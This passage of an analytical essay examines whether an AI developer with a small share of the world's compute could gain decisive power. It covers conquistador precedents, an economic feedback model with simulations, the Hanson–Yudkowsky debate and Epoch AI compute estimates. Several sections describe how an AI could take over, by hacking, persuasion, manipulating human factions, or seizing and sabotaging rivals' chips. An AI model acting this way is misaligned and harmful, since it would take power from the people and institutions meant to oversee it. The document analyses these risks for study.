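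The same commenter reads the history of Go differently, estimating that going from a skilled human to a strongly superhuman level took 30 to 300 times as much compute, and that earlier Go programs had spent years getting through the human range. Another commenter argues that evolution works in small steps, so the brain must combine many separate improvements, each useful by itself, and researchers who found half of them would have a useful but limited AI. A third replies that researchers need not follow evolution's order, and that someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece goes in.

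Byrnes answers that the early versions will exist but nobody will care about them. Language models can already do a great deal, so a new method attracts attention and money only when it does something they can't, and by then it is nearly finished. This is possible, but only if every large developer ignores a promising method until then. The newcomer would also face more capable rivals than when he wrote in June 2025, because language models have kept improving.

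Less extreme forecasts can also favour a small developer. A commenter on the essay *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* expects better software to bring a 10- to 1,000-fold gain before progress has to wait for new hardware. The middle of that range, a hundredfold gain over 6 to 12 months, would let a developer with 1% of the world's compute match everyone else combined, provided it kept its methods secret throughout.

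### Small forces that won

A few people in history have taken over much larger societies with hardly any resources. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses three such cases to argue that an AI with few resources might do the same.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and a few cannons, and within about two years he had conquered the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He captured the emperor at what was supposed to be a peaceful meeting and gave orders through him. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean's trade, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers at a time. In several of his battles the other side had more cannons and gunpowder.

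Kokotajlo thinks better weapons were only part of the reason. The Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, perhaps because they had practised in earlier conquests, and they knew when they could get away with breaking a promise. Amadori and colleagues quote a stronger comparison from Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who write that a country with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Kokotajlo's argument is more worrying in one way, because it requires only a moderate advantage.

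One objection is that the conquistadors had local allies. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so his own men were roughly 1% of his army. Kokotajlo thinks this supports his argument, since winning allies was part of the skill. An AI could likewise advise one human faction against another and gradually take over from the people it was helping. But by the end, Cortés's army was about as large as the Aztecs'. If chips are like soldiers, this suggests that a leader can start with a small share but may need to direct a large one before it can win.

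The objection about disease is harder to judge. Smallpox killed many people on all sides during the war in Mexico, and the Incas had just been through both a plague and a civil war. After readers raised this, Kokotajlo added that such takeovers might happen only in times of chaos. He withdrew that qualification after reading three long histories of the conquests. Afonso's success is Kokotajlo's best evidence because neither plague nor civil war explains it, but Afonso wanted ports, not whole empires.

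Kokotajlo also denies that he picked his cases to suit the argument. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be a third such conqueror at around the same time, and then found Afonso. He points out that all three came from one small region within a few decades, which is hard to put down to luck. But he was looking for a success, and to know how often such a small force wins, one would also have to count all the expeditions that failed. The cases show that a takeover from a tiny base is possible, but they are weak evidence of how likely it is.

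### From better thinking to power

Even a brilliant plan takes time to carry out. Wu's example is the atomic bomb. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the United States didn't test a bomb until July 1945. Being the only country with the bomb didn't give it control of the world, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, with help from stolen designs. Wu adds that rivals only need to stop the leader from dominating them, which usually takes less time than matching everything it can do.

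For a leader with a small share of the world's chips, the realistic routes to power are those that rely mainly on software, because they need much less building. Amadori and colleagues list the weapons that believers in the dominance doctrine expect from advanced AI. Drone swarms and missile defences need factories, which a developer with few chips probably doesn't have either. A cyberattack that stops an enemy from retaliating mostly needs software. Kokotajlo thinks an AI could take over without any new physical technology, by using better software for hacking, military intelligence and persuasion.

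Extra intelligence also helps little with some tasks. A genius plays noughts and crosses no better than a careful child. One commenter on Byrnes's essay observes that a brilliant mathematician can outdo everyone else in the field, but that biology depends on experiments, which can't be rushed. A leader might therefore be unbeatable at finding software flaws but only slightly ahead at developing a drug. To dominate others with a small share of computing power, it would need at least one decisive task that rewards better thinking and can be finished before rivals respond.

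If a few chips are enough for the leader, they are also enough for its imitators. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people and groups to be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known, and he doesn't think governments could keep track of them. Secrecy would then matter more than chips at first, but he still worries that the first superintelligence could use its head start to take chips from the others or sabotage their work.

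The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested using weaker AI systems, under human control, to take such unexploited opportunities before a dangerous AI can. These systems might, for instance, secure vulnerable chips or make the investments that a more capable system would otherwise profit from. Byrnes doubts this would be enough, because the weaker systems can only take the opportunities they can detect.

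## The case that dominance depends on economic feedback

A leader that can't win within weeks has to stay ahead for years. Its initial share of the world's compute then matters less than whether its lead grows or shrinks. The leader can use income from its lead to buy more chips and widen it, but rivals may copy the leader's methods faster than the leader finds new ones.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a mathematical model of this process for RAND. He uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean that feedback keeps widening an early lead in AI until nothing the follower can do in time would restore the balance. The term refers to whether the gap is growing rather than how large it is, so a leader could have this advantage when only 10% ahead or lack it when twice as rich as the follower. Sytsma doesn't claim that the advantage would let the leader coerce anybody, but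 advocates of an AGI race expect massive economic and technological superiority to turn into military superiority, according to *Against racing to AGI*.

### Two economies and the gaps between them

Sytsma models two economies, a leader and a follower. Each makes a single product using capital, human workers and AI workers. He assumes that AI can do any job a person can, so total labour is the sum of human and AI labour.

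He then follows four gaps between the two economies. The technology gap, T, is the difference in how productive each unit of labour is. The deployment gap, D, is the difference in how much AI labour each economy uses. H is the gap in hardware for running AI, and K is the gap in other capital, such as buildings and machines. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means they are equal, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. Together they determine the income gap, Y:

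Y = 0.3K + 0.7(T + D)

The 0.3 is the usual share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Sytsma gives the leader a temporary head start, and once it is over the gaps change like this:

yearly change in T = λT × T + β × D

yearly change in D = λD × D + ρ × T

yearly change in H = λH × H + μ × Y

Each line has one term for how a gap changes by itself (λ) and one for what another gap adds to it. The leader learns how to improve AI by using it widely (β), better AI is worth using more widely (ρ), and a richer economy can buy more hardware (μ). The three λs are usually negative, because followers imitate the leader and catch up. A λ of −0.14, for example, would halve a gap in about five years if nothing else affected it.

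| Symbol | What it measures | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| λT | Whether a technology lead fades (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research goes out of date; estimates for automated AI research |
| λD | How fast a deployment lead fades | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| λH | How fast a hardware lead fades | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip factories and data centres |
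| β | How much deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 | No evidence available |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 | No evidence available |
| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Today's spending up to wartime mobilisation |

Capital can adjust quickly or slowly. If it adjusts quickly, investors immediately build whatever the leader's higher productivity justifies, so the capital gap K and the income gap Y both equal T + D. If it adjusts slowly, K moves towards Y by only 7% to 12% of the difference each year. If the leader suddenly becomes twice as productive, its income doubles at once with fast capital. With slow capital, its income is at first only 1.6 times the follower's and takes years to reach double, and the follower can use those years to catch up.

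### When hardware is scarce

The leader may want to deploy more AI than its hardware can run. Sytsma treats hardware as limiting deployment when the deployment gap, D, is larger than the hardware gap, H. In that case, β multiplies H instead of D, because the leader can learn only from AI that is running. A further term, τ × (D − H), with τ between 0.1 and 0.9, pulls D back towards H.

Fast or slow capital and plentiful or scarce hardware make four cases:

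| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast capital** | The lead grows if β × ρ is greater than λT × λD | The lead grows if β × μ is greater than λT × (λH + μ) |
| **Slow capital** | Same condition, but the income gap opens more slowly | Capital becomes part of the loop, and no simple condition exists |

These conditions apply when λT is negative. When λT is positive, a technology lead reinforces itself, which is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion. The lead then grows in all four cases for any values in his ranges.

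In the plentiful-hardware condition, β × ρ is the strength of the loop between using AI and improving it, and λT × λD is the strength of imitation. The lead can therefore grow without an intelligence explosion, even while rivals constantly copy the leader. When hardware is scarce, the loop has to go through earning income and buying more hardware, which is usually a much weaker link.

In Sytsma's illustrative "stable gap" case, the lead grows when hardware is plentiful and shrinks when it is scarce. All three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, the lead grows because β × ρ is 0.08, which exceeds λT × λD, at about 0.02. With scarce hardware, β × μ is 0.01, below the 0.015 it would have to exceed for the lead to grow, and the lead takes about 30 years to halve. Scarce chips hold this leader back, but they also slow the follower's recovery.

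### A lead that grows without an intelligence explosion

In another case, the "development flywheel", rivals catch up quickly (all three λs are −0.2), but deployment and technology improve each other very strongly (β and ρ are both 0.9), and μ is 0.1. For six months the leader gains 0.5 a year in technology, deployment and hardware, which puts it about 0.25, or 28%, ahead in each.

The leader now wants to deploy much more AI but doesn't have enough hardware. With fast capital, the income gap is the technology gap plus the hardware gap (T + H), or 0.5. Over the next year, imitation takes 0.05 off the technology gap and learning adds 0.225, so the gap grows to about 0.43. Imitation also takes 0.05 off the hardware gap and the leader's extra income adds 0.05, so that gap stays the same at first. But as technology raises the leader's income, the hardware gap starts to grow too, and the leader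 learns faster.

If the early advantages end abruptly, the leader's income under the equations is about 4 times the follower's after another 5 years, 22 times after 10, and 100 times before the end of the 13th year.

This result depends heavily on μ. Sytsma chose his range for μ to represent extra spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3% to 10% of GDP a year. The lower figure is close to worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025. The upper figure, which the flywheel case uses, would be spending on a wartime scale. If μ were below about 0.036, or roughly 3.6% of GDP, the same lead would shrink once hardware became scarce.

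### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing new values at random from their ranges each time (a Monte Carlo simulation). He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, tried fast and slow capital with each, and followed the gaps for 20 years. He singled out the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. At that point, a leader with a μ of 0.1 would spend as much on hardware in one year as the follower's whole economy produces in ten.

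| Head start | Capital | Lead shrinks | Lead grows but stays under 100-fold | Reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The leader gained a decisive economic advantage in 79% of the 4,000 runs and reached a 100-fold lead in 51%. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead grew.

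The 79% is less alarming than it looks because it includes the 28% of runs in which the lead was growing but hadn't reached 100-fold. In those runs, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 1.3 times the follower's, a gap that exists between many pairs of rich countries today. A gap that small hardly fits Sytsma's own definition, which requires that the follower can't catch up in any period that matters.

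The 51% depends mostly on how often Sytsma assumed an intelligence explosion. Of the 2,024 runs that reached 100-fold, 1,942 had a positive λT. In another 80, the main driver was the loop from income to hardware. The loop between deployment and technology alone was the main driver in only 2, because growing deployment usually runs into a shortage of hardware. Runs with an intelligence explosion took about 10 years on average to reach 100-fold, and the other runs took longer.

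λT was equally likely to take any value between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a positive value. Roughly 78% of those reached 100-fold, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500. Someone who doubts that AI progress will reinforce itself but accepts the rest of the model would therefore expect extreme dominance in about 5% of cases rather than half.

The upper limit of 0.50 is mostly guesswork. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automated research would make software progress three to six times as fast, and uses a factor of four. He then assumes that half of this progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the upper limit would be about 0.1, and only a quarter of the runs would have a positive λT. He also points out that catching up may get easier as the gap grows,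 in which case fewer leads would keep growing, and those that did would end in a very large but finite gap.

### Acting early or late

Sytsma also tested policies a follower could adopt once the leader's income reached five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to build more infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" tries to stop other countries from adopting the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap within 20 years in runs that had been heading for one.

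| | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |

The results in the right-hand column come from only about 80 runs, and those in the middle column partly follow from how Sytsma represented the policies. Medium denial lowers λT by 0.04, so a λT of 0.30 becomes 0.26 and the lead still reinforces itself. Real restrictions on chips might slow an intelligence explosion more than that, depending on how much compute AI research needs.

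Acting earlier helps most when there is an intelligence explosion. In that case, strong denial prevents a 100-fold gap in about 25% of runs if the follower begins while the leader is only slightly ahead. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than strength. That seems right for an intelligence explosion, but without one, strong denial nearly always works even if the follower waits until the leader is five times as rich.

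But a follower with a fifth of the leader's income may not be able to impose such restrictions. It would need to control something the leader can't easily replace, such as the machines that make advanced chips.

### Why leads usually fade

In a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson gave an early argument that leads in AI would fade. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky expected a "foom", which he describes as a jump far beyond everyone else within weeks or hours (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*).

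Hanson's example is an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for improving its own tools. It keeps the best ones secret until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He thinks the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that a few more brilliant ideas would have helped. Most tools also need thousands of small improvements. These usually come from a large community of builders and users, and a company that keeps its tools secret loses that community's help.

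Hanson also says that leads grow when winning once makes it easier to win again, or when success depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when information leaks, or when competitors use common standards or need one another's products. For example, if a leading AI company has to buy its chips from others, part of its gains goes to its suppliers. Hanson thinks the winners' leads were smaller when people developed farming and industry than when life began because information leaked more easily by then.

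Hanson put the chance of a single AI going suddenly from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. But both were picturing a program written by hand, and Hanson thought simulations of human brains would probably come first. His estimate also concerns a sudden jump, so it has little bearing on a lead that grows over ten or twenty years, as in Sytsma's model.

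Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools lacked a tight enough feedback loop between what they produced and the ability to produce more. Human brains had such a loop and did take over. He also pointed out that anybody can copy a good design, but an AI that seizes poorly defended computers can keep other AIs from using them. This is a good point, since an AI that copies another's methods doesn't gain any chips by doing so.

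Events since then have supported parts of both arguments. Leading American companies are within about two months of one another, which fits Hanson's expectation that methods leak. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thinks Yudkowsky greatly overrated clever algorithms compared with getting more resources. But the same discussion includes the point that language models can hardly exchange knowledge except by training on each other's output. This makes sharing between competitors harder than it would be if they could copy useful parts from one system to another.

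### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect slow change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate invention, innovation and diffusion, which Jotwell, a journal of reviews, illustrates with a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and law firms' widespread use of the tool. Each stage can take years, because people have to learn the technology, test it and change how they work. Factories, for example, had electricity long before they reorganised to make good use of it.

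Narayanan adds that 40% of American adults were using generative AI but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are somewhat old, and Anthropic's revenue has since risen 14-fold in a year, so some customers can adopt AI quickly when it is useful enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between an AI's capability and its power. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they argue that this distinction undermines the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous, and they expect people and organisations to stay in control. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later restatement, extends the argument to self-improving AI, arguing that it would still have effects only when people deployed it and that they could limit its power at that stage.

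*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI's effects may be gradual at first but not stay that way. Slow adoption also doesn't necessarily help the follower. If both economies take ten years to adopt AI, the leader earns little from its lead during that time, and rivals have time to copy it. But if the leader takes five years and the follower takes ten, the follower's slower adoption widens the gap.

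Narayanan expects AI to improve by learning from use now that developers have exhausted the text on the internet, so he sees the pace of adoption as limiting the pace of innovation. Sytsma represents the same process with β and treats it as a source of lasting advantage. They could both be right, because a slow process can still favour whoever is ahead. Whether the leader's advantage lasts depends on whether its rivals can also obtain what it learns from its customers.

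Gradual change may also leave a few parties outside ordinary competition. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a slow transition in which competition among many parties settles most things, but it makes an exception for the American and Chinese governments and perhaps the largest companies. These are also the parties most likely to lead in AI.

### If AI can't replace everyone

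Sytsma's assumption that AI replaces human labour perfectly has a large effect on the income gap. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution. An infinite elasticity means that AI can replace people completely, while one below 1 means that the economy needs both, so more and more AI adds less and less. Suppose the leader has 100 units of AI labour for every unit of human labour, and the follower has one. The standard formula, which Sytsma also uses, gives these results:

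| Elasticity of substitution | Leader's total useful labour compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| Infinite | 50 times |
| 2 | 30 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |

Sytsma finds that a decisive economic advantage is possible even if AI is an imperfect substitute for human workers. He argues that human workers matter less as AI does more of the work, so the economy eventually behaves as if substitution were perfect. This holds only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1. If it is 0.5, even unlimited AI labour could only double the follower's total. AGI as he defines it should be able to do every job, but laws might still require a human decision, or customers might insist on a person. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is largely about such limits, and if those limits last, they would prevent a 100-fold gap more reliably than either policy Sytsma tested.

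### If hardware is several things

Sytsma also combines chips, data centres and electricity into a single quantity, H, that the leader can buy with its income, although each has its own limits on how fast supply can grow. He acknowledges that a developer might lack chips for training but lack electricity for serving customers. In that case extra income would help only if it bought whichever was missing, and a leader could have far more chips than its rivals but too little electricity to run them.

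A single H also omits the choice between deployment and research. In the equations, deploying more AI always improves the leader's technology without taking anything away from its research. A real developer may learn a lot from its customers, but the chips that serve them aren't available for research, so the feedback loop is weaker than β implies.

Other simplifications in the model could work for or against the leader. The leader's chip purchases don't leave fewer chips for the follower, though they would if supply were short. The model also omits trade in goods and services. If the leader sold AI services to the follower, both might become richer, but Sytsma notes that the follower might then have less reason to develop its own.

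### A leader with an eighth of the chips

The leader in Sytsma's simulations always starts with at least as much hardware as the follower. If the follower is everyone else combined, a developer with 12% of the world's compute starts with less. Its hardware gap is the natural logarithm of 12/88, or about −2. If it gets 7.3 times as much useful work from each chip, its technology gap is about +2, and the two sides do the same amount of work.

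In Sytsma's equations, this balance wouldn't last. Everyone else runs far more AI and learns more from it, so the technology gap changes by 2λT − 2β a year. The leader's advantage grows only if λT is greater than β. With the flywheel's values, the leader would lose its whole technology lead in about a year. With a λT of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, its lead would grow by 0.8 in the first year. A leader with few chips therefore needs an intelligence explosion strong enough to outweigh what its rivals learn from their customers.

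This calculation assumes that all the rivals share what they learn. Competing companies try to keep it secret, even if a good deal leaks out. Against a single rival with 4% of the world's compute, the same developer would have three times as much hardware, and the feedback from deployment would favour it.

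## Who holds the world's AI compute

The 12% in that example is roughly OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. No developer publishes its compute in H100e, so Epoch AI had to estimate both OpenAI's compute and the world's total, and either estimate could be far off.

According to an estimate from May 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents operating at the end of 2025, or 20% to 30%. The AI labs inside Google and Meta had perhaps another 15%, so the five best-equipped developers probably had less than half of the total.

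In September, Epoch AI published an estimate for each of the five, with a range that it considers 90% likely to contain the true figure. By then xAI had become SpaceXAI, part of the rocket company SpaceX.

| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
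| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 5% |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e. If only 12 million H100e were running worldwide, that would be slightly more than half, although Google and Meta would then probably have had fewer of their own chips running too. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had more compute.

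### From gigawatts and dollars to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over several years. The figures it gave were 0.2 gigawatts for the end of 2023, 0.6 for a year later and 1.9 for the end of 2025. To convert these figures, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year were the same mix that Nvidia was selling at about that time.

Suppose OpenAI added 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sold equal numbers of H100s, which need 1,500 watts each, and older A100s, which need 1,000. If its chips followed the same mix, OpenAI would have added 40,000 of each, with the H100s using 60 megawatts and the A100s 40. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's peak speed, so the total would be about 53,000 H100e.

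The result depends heavily on the mix of chips. By Epoch AI's more exact power figures, 1.9 gigawatts would power about 1.3 million H100e if every chip were an H100, but 2.3 million if every chip were a newer GB200. If the 1.9 gigawatts covered whole buildings, OpenAI had just over a million H100e. Epoch AI puts the chance of this at 10% in its model, because technology companies usually quote the power of the computing equipment alone.

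A developer's spending gives a separate estimate of its compute. At the end of 2024, Anthropic was spending about $3.6 billion a year on compute. Renting one H100e for $1.95 an hour costs about $17,000 a year, so Anthropic had roughly 210,000 of them. The same method gives OpenAI 1.64 million at the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million estimated from its power figures. This agreement is reassuring because the two methods use mostly different data.

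The spending and power estimates agree less well for 2024. OpenAI had an estimated 506,000 H100e at the end of that year based on spending, but 384,000 based on power. Its compute therefore grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 by the power method but only 3.2-fold by the spending method, which is hardly faster than the world's. Epoch AI trusts the power figures more because OpenAI disclosed them directly, while estimating the fleet on one date from a year's spending takes more assumptions.

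The estimate of Anthropic's compute for 2025 starts from the 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI estimated in a memo to its investors. OpenAI had an obvious reason to understate its rival's compute, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's, which by itself would suggest an even smaller fleet. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and a site in Mississippi probably supplied up to 200,000 more. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere, so a total of over a million H100e is believable.

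SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because nearly all its chips were in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, which SpaceX describes in its filings.

### Why Google and Meta are hard to split

Google's total compute is fairly clear, but Google DeepMind's share is harder to work out. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 and had perhaps 3.4 million of them running. Its finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud, but that half didn't all go to outsiders' own models, because Google Cloud also sells access to DeepMind's Gemini models.

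Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

DeepMind's part of Google's compute = 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

That gives 1.58 million H100e, but the true share could be from a third to two-thirds. One reason to think it was large is that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent almost $17 billion in 2025 on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research. That is equal to about 90% of OpenAI's total research and development spending, and Google gets its chips more cheaply than OpenAI does. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that training at DeepMind took about 40% of Google's compute. This is hard to reconcile with half going to the cloud business, which would leave only 10% for search, advertising, maps and the consumer version of Gemini.

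Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e and had about 1.7 million running. The evidence on how it divided its chips is weaker. Analysts said on a podcast in mid-2025 that 50% to 60% of them went to recommender systems, the models that choose posts and advertisements. Meta had said that most of its capital spending in 2025 would go to its core business, but that spending includes buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. If 70% of the spending was on AI and the core business took 51% of the total, recommender systems might have received as little as 30% of the AI spending. Epoch AI estimates that about half went to Meta Superintelligence Labs, and describes its own range as "vibe-sy".

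### Errors in the world total

Any share of the world's AI compute also depends on an imperfect estimate of the total. Nvidia supplies over 60% of that total, and its sales are the best known because it reports them in some detail. The estimate for Amazon's chips is the least certain. The count leaves out smaller chip designers and doesn't subtract retired chips, though according to Epoch AI, most of the stock is so new that retirements hardly matter.

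A larger error could come from the delay between sale and use. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by late 2025 it was down to weeks. Other chips waited much longer. Applying a typical delay to all chips can give the wrong total when sales are growing fast. Suppose two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest are used immediately, so the typical delay is a year. Cumulative sales were about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 20 million a year later. Applying the one-year delay to every chip gives 6.7 million H100e operating at the end of 2025, but the correct total in this example is about 11 million.

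H100e can also be a poor measure of what a fleet can do. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a finding from November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute grew 2.6-fold. The newest chips have better memory and connections as well as higher peak speed. A developer with mostly new chips could therefore have a larger share of the world's inference capacity than its share of H100e suggests.

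### What the rest of the compute does

Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned about a quarter of the world total, Meta about a tenth, and the other three together about a third. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so ownership is much more concentrated than use.

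If 16 million H100e were operating, the five developers left about 10 million for everyone else. Outside their AI labs, Google and Meta used or rented out perhaps 3 million of these. A good part of that went to recommender systems, which earn a lot of money. Meta attributes much of a 30% rise in the time people spend watching Instagram videos to them.

The remaining 7 million or so is much less clear, and Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown. Cloud companies rent chips to smaller developers and to businesses that run open-weight models. Microsoft uses up to about 400,000 H100e to run its copies of OpenAI's models. Amazon and Microsoft also train large models themselves, and their labs may have more compute than outsiders realise. Chinese companies own about a million H100e, but the estimates don't cover Chinese developers. A leader couldn't simply take all this compute, since many customers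 have multi-year contracts.

### What has changed in 2026

Nobody has published comparable estimates for 2026, but several companies have disclosed or agreed to large additions of compute. In testimony, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. Since newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute to roughly quadruple again. If it does, and the world's compute triples, OpenAI's share will rise from 11–15% to about 15–19% by the end of the year.

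Anthropic planned to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter, nearly as much as it spent in all of 2025. In the first half of the year, Project Rainier's Indiana campus grew by about 200,000 H100 equivalents, and Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 added about 280,000 more.

Even after that deal, SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e by the middle of 2026, according to Epoch AI, nearly double the 0.6 million it had at the end of 2025. But if the world's stock kept growing as fast as it had in 2025, it grew about 1.7-fold in those six months, and SpaceXAI still had only about 4% of the total.

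### How quickly two developers could take most of it

Epoch AI uses a simple example to show how fast shares can change. Two developers start with 20% of the world's compute. Theirs quadruples every year, as OpenAI's roughly did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's triples. Their share is therefore multiplied by 4/3 each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The table starts with 100 units of compute in the world.

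| Year | Two developers | Everyone else | World | Developers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| 1 | 80 | 220 | 300 | 27% |
| 2 | 320 | 580 | 900 | 36% |
| 3 | 1,280 | 1,420 | 2,700 | 47% |
| 4 | 5,120 | 2,980 | 8,100 | 63% |
| 5 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 24,300 | 84% |

Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% just before the end of the fifth. The first year is realistic, because the two developers take 60 of the 200 new units, or 30%, the share Dylan Patel says OpenAI and Anthropic are taking in 2026. But by the fifth year they take 95% of all new compute, and everyone else's compute grows by only 28%, compared with 2.75-fold in the first year. Google and Meta would have to nearly stop expanding their own use of AI or lose most of their chips to the two leaders. If everyone else's compute kept growing 2.75-fold a year, the two developers would have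 62% after five years instead of 84%.

The example is also very sensitive to the difference between the two growth rates. Epoch AI puts the world's average growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year, while the more recent figure is 2.6-fold. The slower growth rate for the two developers in the table below comes from applying the spending method to OpenAI in 2025.

| Two developers' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Time to double their share | Share after five years |
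|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.6 years | Impossible: they reach 100% in under four years |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 years | 84% |
| 4-fold | 3.3-fold | 3.6 years | 52% |
| 3.2-fold | 3-fold | 11 years | 28% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | Never | 20% |

The present data are too uncertain to rule out any of these growth rates. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be gaining share, because their spending has grown faster than the industry's, but the five-year figure is little more than an illustration, even if investors keep funding such growth. It also combines the shares of two competitors. Starting from 11%, OpenAI alone would have about 46% after five years at the example's rates.

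### Countries

People often say that the United States and China together have 90% of the world's AI compute. This matches Epoch AI's May 2025 data on GPU clusters (large groups of connected AI chips), which put about 75% of global performance in the United States and 15% in China. The Federal Reserve (2026), using the same source, warns that the Chinese data are a lower bound because they include only verified systems.

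Newer estimates count chips instead of clusters. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists one from October 2026 that uses customs records and Chinese production figures.

| Date | What the share measures | United States | China | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Performance of known clusters, by location | 75% | 15% | 90% |
| October 2026 | AI compute since 2022, by location | 72% | 10% | 82% |
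| End of 2025 | Compute sold, by owner | At least 71% | Just over 5% | At least 76% |

The 90% figure fairly described the known clusters in 2025, but 82% is probably closer for all AI chips. The last row is a minimum because it includes only the five hyperscalers for the United States and leaves out smuggled chips for China.

Epoch AI estimates the amount of compute smuggled into China in two ways. It collects alleged cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain, then adjusts for false reports and undetected cases. Separately, it estimates how many smuggled chips dealers in China sell. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and be sold by a dealer, so the two totals should agree, and their ranges overlap. The central estimate is 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the central estimate brings China's share to about 9% of all compute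 sold, close to the customs estimate, and adding the top of the range would bring it to about 13%.

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at about 5%. Britain and Germany used to be important in conventional supercomputing but now have only marginal roles in AI.

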